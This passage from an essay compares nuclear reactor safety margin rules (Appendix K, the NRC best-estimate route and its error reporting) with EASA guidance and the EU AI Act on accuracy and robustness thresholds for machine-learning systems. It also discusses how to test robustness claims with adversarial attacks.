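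The rules date from January 1974 and originally required a calculation with prescribed pessimistic assumptions, known as Appendix K. A plant passed if the calculated temperature stayed below 2,200 °F, and it made no difference if the fuel was likely to stay much cooler. The calculated temperature corresponds to U and the limit to t. According to the journal article *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, the Appendix K model was unsuitable for predicting what would happen in an accident, and nobody had quantified how conservative it was.

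The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) explains that Appendix K's conservatism restricted the operation of some plants unnecessarily and diverted effort from safety to analyses with "assumptions known to be nonphysical". By then, an extensive research programme had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones, and by roughly how much.

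In 1988 the NRC therefore allowed a second route. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, explains that operators may use a realistic calculation if they quantify its uncertainty. The result must stay within the limit with a probability of 95%. One accepted method is to add two standard deviations to the best estimate. For example, a best estimate of 1,700 °F with a standard deviation of 100 °F gives 1,900 °F, which passes. The same estimate with a standard deviation of 300 °F gives 2,300 °F, which fails.

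The 95% covers uncertainty in the calculation, not the choice of accident. Operators still have to consider a range of pipe breaks and find the most severe. The equivalent for a learned system would be to allow for measurement uncertainty while still searching for the worst corruption.

In 2000 the NRC noted that most evaluations still relied on the conservative route, Appendix K. That makes sense because an operator whose pessimistic calculation already passes has little need for a more accurate one.

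The regulation also requires the operator to report, within 30 days, any error in the calculation that changes the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F, even if the corrected temperature is still below the limit. Several smaller errors must also be reported if their sizes add up to more than 50 °F. Errors of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F, not zero. Machine-learning papers have no comparable rule, and a large gap between the measured error and the bound makes it easy to overlook a wrong constant.

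### Loose guarantees in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", but acknowledges that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too high without an unreasonable amount of training data.

The guidance includes a bound based on the VC dimension. To guarantee that the error on new data is within one percentage point of the training error, this bound requires about 124,000 training examples for each unit of VC dimension, so a network with a VC dimension of 100,000 would need about 12 billion examples.

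EASA suggests that applicants use bounds from a separate test set until better bounds are available. With about 15,000 independent test examples, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the true error is at most one percentage point above the error measured on the test set. Like other statistical limits, this bound does not cover deliberate corruption.

EASA also asks applicants to check their generalization bounds against test data, which can only catch bounds that are too low. Other requirements are more useful for judging safety. Applicants have to define acceptable levels of robustness in advance, test the model in unusual conditions and on adversarial cases, and use the final test performance in the safety assessment. EASA mentions that optimization programs could imitate an adversary. It considers formal proofs promising but so far limited to small regions around particular inputs.

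Unlike the NRC, EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant, because they depend on the use. This is reasonable for a new technology, but somebody then has to check that the applicant's threshold is strict enough. EASA has since published the results of a two-year research project on ways to meet its requirements. Generalization guarantees were one of the project's three main topics.

### What European law requires

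The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 covers resilience to errors and faults and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

A developer therefore has to choose t before the test, and reporting that the error was 4% of some bound would not meet this requirement. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds, specify how strong the attacks must be or require a proof. Levy and Perl want a public authority to supply the missing numerical standard.

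Harmonized standards are supposed to provide more detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting them, including one on accuracy and robustness. A system that follows a harmonized standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so a standard that accepted a small ratio as evidence could do real harm.

EASA has proposed its own detailed specifications on trustworthy AI for aviation, in response to the same part of the Act. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

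The Act's timetable has also changed. According to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), new rules apply from 2 December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk requirements to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### If nobody knows the threshold

Researchers can report the interval even if they can't set a threshold because they don't know who will use their system. Each user can then apply their own threshold without repeating the experiment.

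A developer can often work out an error-rate threshold for a particular use from the costs. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs $10,000, and a person can make the decision for $50 with practically no mistakes. Automation is then worthwhile only if its error rate is below 0.5%. Aircraft engineers base the threshold on how serious a failure would be. Levy and Perl give the example of flight control, where the limit is one failure in a billion hours.

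Such estimates are rough, and people will disagree about them. But anyone who calls a system safe has already assumed some threshold, and stating it lets others object to it.

### If strong attacks cost too much

A strong attack can take a lot of work, especially if somebody has to design it for one particular system, but it is often unnecessary. If the bound is below the threshold, no attack can change the verdict, though a quick one is still useful for finding bugs. If a quick attack pushes the error above the threshold, the system has failed and the search can stop. A strong attack is needed only when neither the bound nor a quick attack has settled the verdict.

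In that case, testers can attack fewer examples more thoroughly. If a strong attack breaks 40 of 100 randomly chosen images, the error rate on all images is very probably above 30%, which refutes a claim of 20%. A weak attack on 10,000 images might have broken only 10% of them. Testers who don't have enough compute even for this can report the weak attack, how much compute it used and the verdict "undecided".
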